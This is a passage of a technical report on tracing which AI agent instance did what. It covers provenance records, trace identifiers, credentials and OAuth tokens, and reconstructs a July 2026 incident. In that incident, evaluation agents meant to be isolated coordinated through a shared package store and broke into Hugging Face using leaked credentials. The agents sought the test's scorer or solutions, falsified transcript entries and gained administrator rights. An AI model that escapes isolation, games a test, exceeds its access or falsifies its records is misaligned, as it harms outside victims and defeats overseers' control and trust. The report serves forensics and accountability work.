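  SELECT * FROM runs WHERE instance = 'run_B_7Qm2'
  UNION
  SELECT runs.* FROM runs JOIN family ON runs.instance = family.parent
)
SELECT instance, parent, kind, start_time FROM family;
```

The query starts with B's record and follows the parent links until it reaches a record with no parent. Reversing the join condition lists descendants instead. Searching for the configuration hash finds every other run with the same instructions, so the company knows which other jobs to check for wrongly deleted customers.

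Step 5 works only if the first record in the family includes what triggered the run. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts this in an "envelope", a file that is written once at the start of a run and contains the agent's identity, the trigger and the chain of authority behind it.

### Missing and contradictory records

One gap can change the answer a great deal:

| What is missing | Result of the search | What the investigator can still establish |
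|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's record | B, then an identifier with no record | A, B and C had the same parent, but its origin is unknown |
| B's record | An identifier from the session list and nothing more | One instance made the deletions, but its parent and configuration are unknown |
| Session list | Nothing | Three instances were running at the time |
| Record of a fourth sub-agent, D | A, B and C look like the whole family | Nothing points to the gap |

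The missing record for D is the most dangerous of these. If the session list were gone too, an investigator might rule out A and C and blame B, even though D deleted the customer records. The company can guard against this by having the orchestrator record how many instances it started in its closing entry.

Software that reads lineage records shouldn't guess at missing links. *AgentTriage* (2026) accepts a parent only on explicit evidence, such as a recorded parent identifier. Closeness in time, the same tool name or similar text isn't enough. If a parent's record is missing, the unresolved reference stays visible, and the child isn't attached to the preceding event instead.

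Contradictions are easier to find than gaps. W3C's *PROV Constraints* sets out checks for records of past activities in general, and several carry over to agents:

- *One identifier, one run.* A start entry and an end entry for B can merge into one record. Two entries with different start times for B can't, so the record is invalid.
- *A start comes before its end.* B's deletions must also fall between the two.
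- *No circular order.* If the records imply both that the orchestrator started before B and that B started before the orchestrator, at least one of them is wrong.

The last check uses the recorded relations instead of clock times, so a slow clock on one machine doesn't make a true record invalid.

A company should also check that every parent has a record and was running when it triggered the child. W3C's rules don't require the record, because they allow incomplete descriptions. They do require the parent to have produced the trigger, such as a task message, during its own run and before the child starts. The child can therefore start after the parent has ended, as happens when a task waits in a queue. Requiring the parent to still be running when the child starts would raise a false alarm for every such task.

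A false record can pass all of these checks if it is consistent. For example, a child might name as its parent any instance whose record it can see. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) addresses this for agents run by different organisations by requiring a signature from both sides of each link. In a test on one machine, all 30 properly signed tasks passed, and the verifier rejected a claim that only the child's side had signed. The average task took 813 milliseconds with the evidence and 771 without. But the orchestrator and B belong to one company, and Liu and Yu consider a simpler chain of signed records adequate within a single organisation.

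### Started by, instructed by, influenced by

Even a complete family tree of instances, like a call tree, doesn't link the deletions to the faulty list that A wrote and B used. B has one parent, but any number of instances can influence it through messages and files, so a record that includes those messages and files is a graph rather than a tree.

The graph can contain loops. If B asks A to check a list and A sends back a corrected one, each has influenced the other. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that some methods for deleting data along with everything derived from it assume a complete graph without loops, so they don't handle circular delegation. In this example, giving each message and file version its own node removes the loop, because A's corrected list comes after B's request.

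An investigator should distinguish three relations. "Started by" is the link in the lineage record. "Instructed by" links an instance to whoever told it what to do, possibly the instance that started it or one that sent it a message later. "Influenced by" covers anything the instance took in, including material nobody meant as an instruction.

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), the data model that the constraints belong to, has relations for all three. It describes the world with *entities* (things such as files and messages), *activities* (things that happen over a period) and *agents* (people, software or anything else that bears some responsibility for an activity).

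| Relation | In the example | In PROV |
|---|---|---|
| Started by | The orchestrator started B's run with a task message | `wasStartedBy` |
| Instructed by | The orchestrator told B to delete everyone on the list | `wasInformedBy` for the message; `actedOnBehalfOf` for the authority |
| Influenced by | B read a list that A had written | `wasGeneratedBy` and `used` |

In PROV's notation, with the times left out, the main links are:

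```
wasStartedBy(run_B, task_B, run_orch, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(agent_B, agent_orch, run_B)
wasGeneratedBy(list_A, run_A, -)
used(run_B, list_A, -)
```

B appears as both an activity, `run_B`, and an agent, `agent_B`, because only an activity can have a starter and only an agent can act on another's behalf. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that following the `actedOnBehalfOf` links reproduces the whole delegation chain.

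The sender of a task isn't always the source of the instruction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a handoff entry with separate fields for the sender, the receiver and the instruction's source. In its example, the source is "retrieved content". If an address field had contained a hidden command to delete customers, and A had passed it to B, such an entry could show that the instruction came from the customer table.

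Influence is the hardest of the three to establish. Every specific relation in PROV implies the general one, `wasInfluencedBy`, so a search for it returns everything that might have mattered. But the fact that an agent read a file doesn't prove that the file affected what it did. W3C's example is a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, B could have read A's list and then deleted customers who weren't on it. If A corrected the list at 14:05, the investigator also has to know which version B read. *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of lineage, which records what each stored item replaced and what later work depends on it.

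*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes influence from support. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without giving a good reason for it. The graph might show that A's list led B to delete customer 88213, but someone still has to compare the records to learn whether that customer was a duplicate.

### PROV-AGENT and the work that followed

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV with types for AI agents, their tool executions and their calls to a model. Each tool execution links to its agent, its inputs and outputs, and the model calls that informed it. Each model call links to its prompt, model and reply. Flowcept, an existing open-source provenance system, records this information after a programmer adds one line above a tool's code and wraps the model.

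Souza and colleagues tried it on a workflow that mimics a planned 3D-printing process at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer of a metal part, a physics model and a scoring routine rate the options for the next layer, and an agent chooses one. Each choice feeds into the next, so an early error can spread through thousands of layers. Five example queries trace a decision back to the first sensor data, retrieve the prompt behind a surprising choice, or follow an error forward. They call the evaluation preliminary, and it doesn't measure how accurate the graph is or how much the recording slows the workflow.

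PROV-AGENT would help more with A's faulty list than with telling B from C. The software creates an agent entry when an MCP server starts, and the entry contains only an identifier and a name. A, B and C shared one tool server, so they would probably have shared one entry. The model allows several agents in one graph, but Souza and colleagues don't describe a relation for one agent starting another.

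PROV has no types for AI systems and no interface for querying agent runs, as *NovaFabric* (2026) points out, so each project has to add its own. NovaFabric maps its links to PROV's relations and seals the records so that any changes can be detected. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* compares the agent's own account with logs from three separate recorders, for tool calls, shell commands and file changes, and scores how well they match.

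Evidence that such records lead to the right answer is still thin. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found no benchmark that tests a complete provenance chain, and they list lineage across several agents as an open problem. The closest measurement is Shah and Kathrotia's test with planted faults. Their records located the faulty step in 98.3% of runs, but in only 48.3% without the fields that connect each piece of text to its sources. Ordinary OpenTelemetry agent spans located it in 10.8%. These results support recording the sources of each piece of text, at least for those faults, but they don't measure the value of recording spawns.

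Recording every influence can also produce a graph that is slow to search. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests recording full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. For the clean-up job, a company could record every start, record every source B read before a deletion, and only summarise A's searches.

### Descent and responsibility

Critics can object that a lineage record shows where an instance came from but not who is to blame. W3C concedes this for PROV, giving the example of a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for the university. All are responsible in some way, but the record doesn't show how much responsibility each one bears. B's ancestors are the orchestrator and, before it, the employee who asked for a clean-up. But the fault may lie with A's list, or with an engineer who gave the agents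 a deletion tool, and neither is an ancestor of B.

Even so, judging responsibility depends on questions that lineage records can answer. In another W3C example, a student publishes a web page about a department. It may not matter which student did it, but it may matter a great deal that the department asked for the page. A record of what started each agent and what instructions it received can establish that kind of fact. *Agent libOS* (2026) limits its claims accordingly. Its links show recorded structural relations, not why a model acted, and its reports identify which evidence is missing.

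This reply holds only if the harness records nothing it lacks evidence for. PROV defines `actedOnBehalfOf` as an assignment of authority and responsibility. A harness that wrote it at every start would assign responsibility automatically, even when B was following a command hidden in a customer's address. It would be safer to write `wasStartedBy` every time and add `actedOnBehalfOf` only with a reference to an approval. B's permissions can't replace that approval, because B's ability to delete may show only that the orchestrator had the same access. *Ring-0 by Default* found in all 45 of its test runs that a sub-agent could write outside its workspace if and only if its parent could.

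In some cases, there may be no satisfactory way to assign responsibility, even with perfect records. Shah and Kathrotia cite an analysis of teams of humans and agents whose actions feed back into one another. According to that analysis, once the team's combined autonomy passes a threshold, no rule for assigning responsibility can meet four basic requirements of accountability at once, and audits can't fix this unless someone restricts the autonomy.

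## A test at scale: reconstructing the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI separately launched each of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so no agent had started another. They were among tens of thousands of parallel runs of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI meant the runs to be isolated. About 1,200 agents in these runs nevertheless exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal store of software packages, and about 700 took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

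A lineage record of what started each agent would have traced every agent back to an OpenAI test run, but it would not have shown which agents directed others. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a redaction), sent hundreds of assignments to others, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. The investigators had to recover these "instructed by" links from the text of the messages.

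### Who held which records

| Source | Records | Main use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 recovered actions, matched with its platform logs | What the attackers did, and when | The agents' instructions and reasoning |
| OpenAI, for Wijk and colleagues | 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board | What agents told each other | Messages sent by other routes |
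| OpenAI, for Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts | Each agent's actions and reasoning | Times of single actions; some missing stretches |
| OpenAI's own report | Alerts, internal systems and files from an outside storage account | How OpenAI found and contained the activity | Wijk and colleagues did not check its claims |

Some of Hugging Face's evidence came from the attackers' side. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that it reconstructed the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. The company grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, spanning 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates that reconstruction to 27 July and says it gives times to the minute and quotes commands word for word.

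Hugging Face describes "an autonomous AI agent", while Wijk and colleagues count about 700 agents. As with the database log in the invented example, a victim's logs can show what happened on a server but may not show how many agents were responsible.

The published totals also count different things. On 20 July, OpenAI copied about 20 million files and folders from the part of the package store that served as the main message board. About 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz", the prefix the agents used for messages. Most of these were fragments, because the agents split large files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, and 1,048,169 entries belonged to only 5,855 files. Wijk and colleagues counted about 63,000 other messages. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions "tens of thousands of automated actions" but a log of "more than 17,000 recorded events". The later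 figure of 17,600 is a count of what the company could recover, so the true number may be higher.

### Selecting the transcripts

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. This kind of search can miss agents whose part in an attack was harder to recognise.

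Wijk and colleagues tested the set of transcripts, which had been chosen for relevance to the attack, against the message board. They drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack, and traced only three of those to transcripts in the set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the same 15. It then drew 2,000 messages, found about 300 that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of those. Allowing for matches the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the attack-related messages came from transcripts in the set.

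Three out of 15 is compatible with a true share from 4% to 48%, so the first test could show that a lot was missing but not how much. The count rose from three to six with the same transcripts and messages, which suggests that the result also depends on search effort and that an author one search misses may still be in the data.

For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It searched ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's location followed by "zz". The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model. Combined with the earlier set, which partly overlapped with this one, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts.

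Searching for a shared location works better here than searching for suspicious acts, because the transcript of an agent that used the board would normally contain the board's location. Even so, the arithmetic implies that about 100 of the earlier transcripts did not match the new rule. Either search alone would have missed some of the material.

Because the transcripts don't directly give the number of attackers, Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read all of them and mark activity that formed part of the attack or clearly served it, including searches for exposed credentials. The figure of 700 depends on that definition and on how the model applied it, and it includes agents that may have taken part only briefly.

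### From a message to the agent that wrote it

The board did not verify who wrote each message. Agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks. PHASEONE10841, which started the main board, and PHASEONE[big], which took over its work, were separate instances with the same task. The investigators at first thought the shared "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a joint project. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name.

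The agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. These made up less than 1% of the total and came after most of the attack was over. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

A transcript offers a better link than a name. If it contains the tool call that wrote a particular text to the board, the message belongs to that run, whatever name appears in it. To find out how often such a link existed, Wijk and colleagues drew another 100 messages at random from those of 7 to 13 July, leaving out file fragments. An AI agent searched every transcript for the point where each message was written, and tried other approaches if the first one failed. They report the exact action for 93 messages, only the agent for six more, and no author for one. Their appendix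 breaks the result down further:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Exact action found | 93 |
| Likely author found, but the message is later than the end of its transcript | 3 |
| Author found, but a container reset had erased that stretch | 2 |
| Likely author found, but no matching action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Likely author of an automatic script found, but not the moment the script sent the message | 1 |
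| No author found | 1 |

These rows add up to 101, so one message may appear twice. A likely candidate is a message a background script sent about three and a half hours after its author's transcript ended, since it fits two of the rows.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's relevant activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. A standard 95% confidence interval for 99 successes in 100 runs from 94.6% to almost 100%, so the first conclusion is likely but slightly stronger than the sample alone can establish. At the low end of that interval, about 3,400 of the 63,000 messages would have authors outside the dataset. For 93 in 100, the interval runs from 86% to 97%, which fits the second conclusion.

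Because the test sampled messages rather than agents, an agent that posted a thousand times had a thousand chances of being selected, while one that posted once could be missing from the dataset with almost no effect on the result. The test also leaves out files and anything agents did at Hugging Face without posting about it.

Some messages went by other routes, including an earlier board in another part of the package store and files on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the store. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate plausible but did not examine it carefully.

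The sample is good evidence that the investigators had most of the conversation, but it cannot be used to clear an individual agent or to show that nobody outside the dataset played an important part.

### Putting times on the actions

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for the actions in between. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those timestamps within the available time and computing power. The investigators instead looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by running the `date` command, and estimated the other times from those.

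Suppose an agent saw the time at 14:00 and again at 14:20, with 40 transcript entries from one to the other. The method treats every entry as equally long, so it places the tenth at 14:05:

```
estimated time = 14:00 + (10 / 40) × 20 minutes = 14:05
```

If one of those first ten entries records a 15-minute scan, the estimate is at least ten minutes too early.

Wijk and colleagues tested the method by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, nine in ten estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covers stretches where a neighbour is close, and it is weaker evidence of accuracy in sparse stretches and at the ends of transcripts. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions.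 The ten times read directly from transcripts were accurate to within a few seconds, and the ten estimated times to within a few minutes.

This is accurate enough to show when the attack grew and which hour an agent joined, but often not the order in which agents joined. In the busiest hour of 11 July, 100 agents joined, one every 36 seconds on average, and many of the estimates could be off by more than that.

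### What weakened the attribution

OpenAI had given many research agents the same credential for the package store, and agents used it for their first message boards in May. OpenAI removed that credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July, before the main board existed. Agents could then share credentials again, this time at Hugging Face, because one of them found user credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Hugging Face would trace a login with one of these credentials to the account's owner, who had nothing to do with the attack. The two reports differ on how many credentials the agent found. Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones, and OpenAI mentions 14.

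Most transcripts are missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some end too early. Others lost their recent part when a container reset returned the agent to an earlier state, though its messages stayed on the board. One agent wondered in its reasoning about messages it had evidently written but did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after first encountering the board.

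Containment also removed evidence when OpenAI replaced the package store on 6 July, after an earlier compromise, and erased the messages agents had left there. OpenAI says it had preserved the old storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the replacement and relied on OpenAI's word that no critical step was missing.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. Agents could also have changed the board before OpenAI copied it, since by 19 July they had administrator rights over the machines that ran the package store. Wijk and colleagues saw attempts to delete messages but none that succeeded, and they think it unlikely that the copy was materially altered.

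The investigation relied on AI for its analysis, a weakness that affects everything else. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free API credits. They produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only partly check. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis omitted that an agent's description of its own work was plainly deceptive.

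GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but doubt they would have detected any. This risk matters more for claims about motives or how many agents took part than for the 93 traced messages, which anyone with the data can check by comparing the text on the board with the recorded tool call.

Hugging Face also used AI to read its log, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models refused to process the attack commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems.

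### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity around its package store. OpenAI says nothing at the time connected this alert with Hugging Face.

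The connection came on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. It contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies compared what they had:

| Clue | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face | What the match suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two credentials | Among the files from the storage account | Already replaced during its own response | Both were dealing with the same theft |
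| A hostname | The address of its internal package store | Present in its investigation | The activity had passed through OpenAI's systems |
| A storage account | The source of the files | Present in its investigation | The attackers used the same place to store material |

Matching credentials alone would not have been conclusive, because two attackers can obtain the same leaked key. OpenAI says the match made a common incident "possible". The hostname is more specific because it belonged to a machine that OpenAI ran. The comparison needed both companies, since an investigator who doesn't know whose machine it is can learn little from a hostname.

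These clues showed which organisation's systems the attack had come through, but they did not identify an agent instance. Investigators could learn more only from OpenAI's transcripts. By then, nine days had passed since an agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers, the same delay as in the invented example.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. On 27 June, its responders linked suspicious internal activity to an ExploitGym run and to an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

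### Corrections to the first accounts

On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that the attacker might be using a hosted model with its safeguards removed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still referred to an unnamed "AI agent framework". OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement the next day. Hugging Face's first account said the attacker had reached internal datasets and credentials, but OpenAI later reported that agents had also downloaded four private code repositories.

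The explanation of the motive also changed. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's belief that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think that most wanted to learn how the test was scored. An AI classifier found that, of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or transcripts for about 30%, so Hugging Face's explanation was incomplete but had some basis. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate.

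Wijk and colleagues also had to correct themselves. Their early search for deception missed the falsified entries, which they found only on their third visit. They had also been unsure whether a name on the board always referred to the same agent. With the larger set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its author, and they found that a name usually referred to one agent throughout.

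### The terms of access

OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry would cover, agreed its seven questions with the investigators, and supplied all the data they analysed. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. The inquiry's scope excluded the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July and the quality of OpenAI's response.

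OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their decisions about the text.

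The investigators' access improved during the work. The original plan was for two days on the premises. On 3 August, the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing data because collecting the rest would take substantial time. The message tests gave the investigators a concrete reason to ask for more. After the count of untraceable messages showed how incomplete the transcripts were, OpenAI supplied the larger set and invited them back.

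However, that count compares a message board with transcripts, and both came from OpenAI. Agreement between them shows that the transcripts cover the board, but it would not reveal agents that OpenAI had left out of both. An outside investigator could make a more independent check by sampling the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's log and looking for the agent behind each one in OpenAI's transcripts. Wijk and colleagues used Hugging Face's timeline for some technical details, but they did not use its log to estimate completeness.

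### Rare events and late discoveries

In July 2026, Anthropic faced a different problem, which was to find a few relevant runs in a large archive. It searched 141,006 stored evaluation runs and found six affected by incidents of its own. A random sample of 100 runs would have had a 0.4% chance of including any of the six, and a 95% chance would have required a sample of about 55,000. Sampling can estimate how complete a collection is, but finding rare cases requires searching the whole archive, and that works only if the archive contains them.

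The twelve-week delay in the Australian case, which involved a Medicare portal, also makes reconstruction harder. An agency that first hears of an intrusion in September has to rely on whatever records its own systems and the agent's operator have kept since June. Hugging Face noticed its intrusion within days and could compare fresh logs with OpenAI a week later.

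## Does an identifier in a record prove which instance acted?

A trace identifier, like the names on the agents' message board in July 2026, doesn't prove who used it. Any program that has seen the value `6c52e1f0937ab84d` can put it into a request, and the tool server will log that request under B's call.

Anyone who knows an *identifier* can repeat it, but only the holder of a secret can produce an *authenticator*, such as a digital signature. A program signs a request by combining it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create a new one. A random trace identifier is hard to guess, but it isn't an authenticator, because the harness sends it to every program that handles the request.

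W3C's Trace Context standard gives its fields only one purpose, "to enable trace correlation", and doesn't claim that they prove which instance acted. A receiver checks that a value has the right length and characters, but a false value can easily pass this check. W3C warns that if a public service continues every trace it receives, an attacker can forge colliding trace identifiers and make the monitoring data unusable. It suggests, among other protections, treating authenticated and unauthenticated requests differently. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) also describes the planned update of the standard as a format for passing on context.

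Agents often call tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), where the same value goes into a message field called `_meta`. The security section of the MCP document on this convention says only that the field may include correlation identifiers and refers developers to their usual rules for handling data. It doesn't add a way to check who wrote the value.

### How a trace can lead to the wrong instance

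A programming error can put the wrong instance's identifier in a record. Suppose one harness process ran all three sub-agents and kept the current span's identifier in a single shared variable. If the harness switched from C to B just before it sent C's deletion request, it would write B's span identifier into the request. Every identifier would be well formed, but the tree would show the deletion under B. W3C lists bugs in the caller among its reasons for treating the header's trace flags as recommendations. The same code writes the parent identifier, so an investigator should be equally careful with it.

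A component can also copy a trace context. W3C allows proxies, and services that don't collect traces, to forward the header unchanged. If B asked such a service to merge two entries and the service deleted one, the deletion would appear directly under B's call, and the service would be missing from the tree. Copies can be accidental too. If the platform started C from a snapshot of B's container, C might inherit an environment variable with B's trace context, and C's spans would appear under B.

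Finally, a caller can deliberately supply a context that belongs to another instance. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* warns that malicious callers could send forged headers to manipulate tracing data, and suggests ignoring or cleaning context from untrusted sources. According to Splunk's *Application instrumentation recommendations*, libraries that follow OpenTelemetry handle incoming context by default, so a company should remove the headers at its firewall or configure the libraries to ignore them.

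An investigator can catch some of these errors by comparing the tool server's record of a call with the harness's. If the tool server recorded a deletion under `6c52…`, the harness should have a span with that identifier for a deletion of the same customer at about the same time. If the span is for a search instead, or for a call that ended two minutes earlier, there has been a mistake. The check works poorly if nobody recorded the arguments, and it may fail if one faulty harness wrote the records for all three sub-agents.

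### When a trace identifier is good enough

Supporters of tracing can reply that a company doesn't have to accept headers from strangers inside its own network. If B's model can only output a request such as "delete customer 88213", and the harness writes the header, the model has no opportunity to choose a false parent. This is a good argument under four conditions:

1. The agents have no tool, such as a shell, that can send requests to the tool server without the harness.
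2. The collector accepts spans only over authenticated connections, and checks that spans labelled B arrive over B's connection.
3. The tool server accepts calls only from the company's own harnesses, and the company removes trace context from outside requests.
4. Developers have tested the passing of context with several sub-agents running at once.

The fourth condition matters because a bug can make even an authenticated harness attach C's call to B's span. The first condition is probably the hardest to meet, since many useful agents run code.

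If all four hold, the trace could show a false parent only if the harness or tool server were compromised, or if the tests had missed a bug. The trace is good enough for most internal work, such as finding the instructions that led to the deletions. It is weaker evidence in a dispute with a customer, who may have no reason to trust the company's harness, tool server or collector.

### A credential for each instance

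The shared credential `crm_agents`, like the one OpenAI's research agents shared, is also an authenticator, but it authenticates a group. When the tool server accepts it, the caller must have had the secret, but could be A, B, C or anyone who copied it from a configuration file. Checking the credential more strictly would not rule out any of them.

The remedy is for the platform to give each instance its own credential when it starts and let that credential expire soon after the work ends. SPIFFE is an open standard for giving running software an identity. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, mention it as one way to supply credentials to a workload, which is a running instance of software. B counts as a workload because it has its own container, but three sub-agents inside one process would be a single workload and could again share a credential. An operator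 might also give every copy of the clean-up agent the same workload name.

A credential of this kind proves that the caller could use a key that the issuer had assigned to a particular name. How strongly it shows that the caller was B depends on how the issuer identified B. If all three containers collected their credentials with the same start-up password, C could have asked for B's. The issuer therefore needs evidence from the platform about which container is asking. B's harness should also create its private key after the container starts, because a key saved in a snapshot would exist in every container started from it.

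A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but it also means that B's credential expired long before 12 March. The investigator needs the issuer's log to learn that a particular key belonged to `run_B_7Qm2`.

### Token exchange and the chain of actors

OAuth is a widely used framework in which a program presents a token to gain limited access to a service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes how a program can trade one token for another, for example when B needs to act for the employee who ordered the clean-up. The standard distinguishes two cases.

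With *impersonation*, B receives a token that identifies only the employee, and the tool server can't distinguish B from that person. If A and C received such tokens too, the log could name the employee 412 times and no sub-agent at all. With *delegation*, the token identifies both parties. The employee is the subject, and an `act` claim identifies the current actor. (A claim is a named statement inside a token.) Earlier actors appear in further `act` claims inside the first:

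```
{
  "sub": "employee_17",
  "act": {
    "sub": "run_B_7Qm2",
    "act": { "sub": "run_orch_1Xc8" }
  }
}
```

If the token server signed these (invented) claims, the signature proves that it issued a token describing B as acting for the employee, with the orchestrator as an earlier actor, but not that the orchestrator approved a deletion. Even the name B is only as reliable as the server's check on who asked for the token. Jones leaves that check to each deployment and warns that without it, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

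The entries for earlier actors are weaker evidence than the entry for the current one. Jones calls them "informational only" and tells receiving services not to consider them when deciding on access. A wrong entry therefore wouldn't make a request fail, so the company might not notice it until an investigation. The standard also doesn't settle how successive token servers should maintain the chain. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six sets of rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to write `act` claims across several token types. Both documents are still drafts.

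### Proof of possession and signed requests

A typical OAuth token is a *bearer* token, which works for whoever has it. If C found B's token in a shared folder and used it, the tool server would log B as the actor. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, prevent this by tying the token to a key:

1. B's harness creates a private and a public key, and signs its request for a token with the private one.
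2. The token server ties the new token to the public key.
3. For every call, the harness signs a fresh proof that contains the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The tool server checks the proof and compares its key with the one tied to the token.

A valid proof shows that someone able to use the private key made it for this method, this address and this token, but it doesn't cover the rest of the request. If the harness sends `DELETE /customers/88213`, the proof covers the customer number because it is part of the address. If the harness sends every tool call to the same address and puts the number in the body, a program in between could change 88213 to 88214 without invalidating the proof. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to prevent such changes. Fett and colleagues stress that a proof by itself doesn't authenticate anyone. The harness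 chose the key, so the token server must have established separately that it was dealing with B.

*HTTP Message Signatures*, by Backman, Richer and Sporny, describes a signature that covers whichever parts of a request the sender chooses. The sender can include the body by signing a header that contains its hash. An encrypted connection protects a request only until the next program decrypts it. If B's connection ends at a gateway, the tool server can still use the signature to check what B's harness signed. A valid signature proves that someone able to use the key signed the chosen parts, but the rest of the request may have changed on the way.

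Signing the `traceparent` header as well would tie the trace to B's key, but a gateway that takes part in tracing has to replace the parent identifier in that header, and the signature would then no longer match. The harness could avoid this by copying the identifier into a separate header that the gateway leaves alone and signing that copy.

The standard also uses "signature" for codes that both sides compute with the same secret, so an investigator has to find out which type the company used. If B and the tool server shared a secret, the server could have produced B's "signature" itself, and the code can't settle a dispute between their operators. A signature made with a private key avoids this problem because the server can check it but can't forge one.

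To check a signature again on 12 March, the investigator needs the signature, the public key and the signed parts of the request. If the log entry reads only `signature=valid`, the investigator has to trust that the tool server performed the check.

### Transaction tokens

Tulshibagwale and colleagues' draft deals with requests that pass through many services inside one company. A central token service issues a signed token for one transaction, and each service passes it on unchanged. The token must contain these claims, among others:

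| Claim | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| `txn` | A unique identifier for the transaction | The clean-up job |
| `sub` | The person or workload on whose behalf the transaction runs | The employee |
| `req_wl` | The workload that requested the token | The orchestrator |
| `scope` | The purpose, as narrowly as possible | Merging duplicates |
| `exp` | The expiry time | A few minutes after issue |

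The token could help the investigator trace the authority for a deletion to the employee's request, but it may not distinguish the sub-agents. If the orchestrator requested one token and passed it to A, B and C, all 412 deletions would arrive with the same token and `req_wl`. The tool server would have to authenticate each caller separately, and the draft forbids using the token to do so. If each sub-agent requested its own token, `req_wl` could identify B as the requester, but another workload could still present the token. The draft states that these tokens don't resist replay, although a service can refuse a `txn` value it has already seen.

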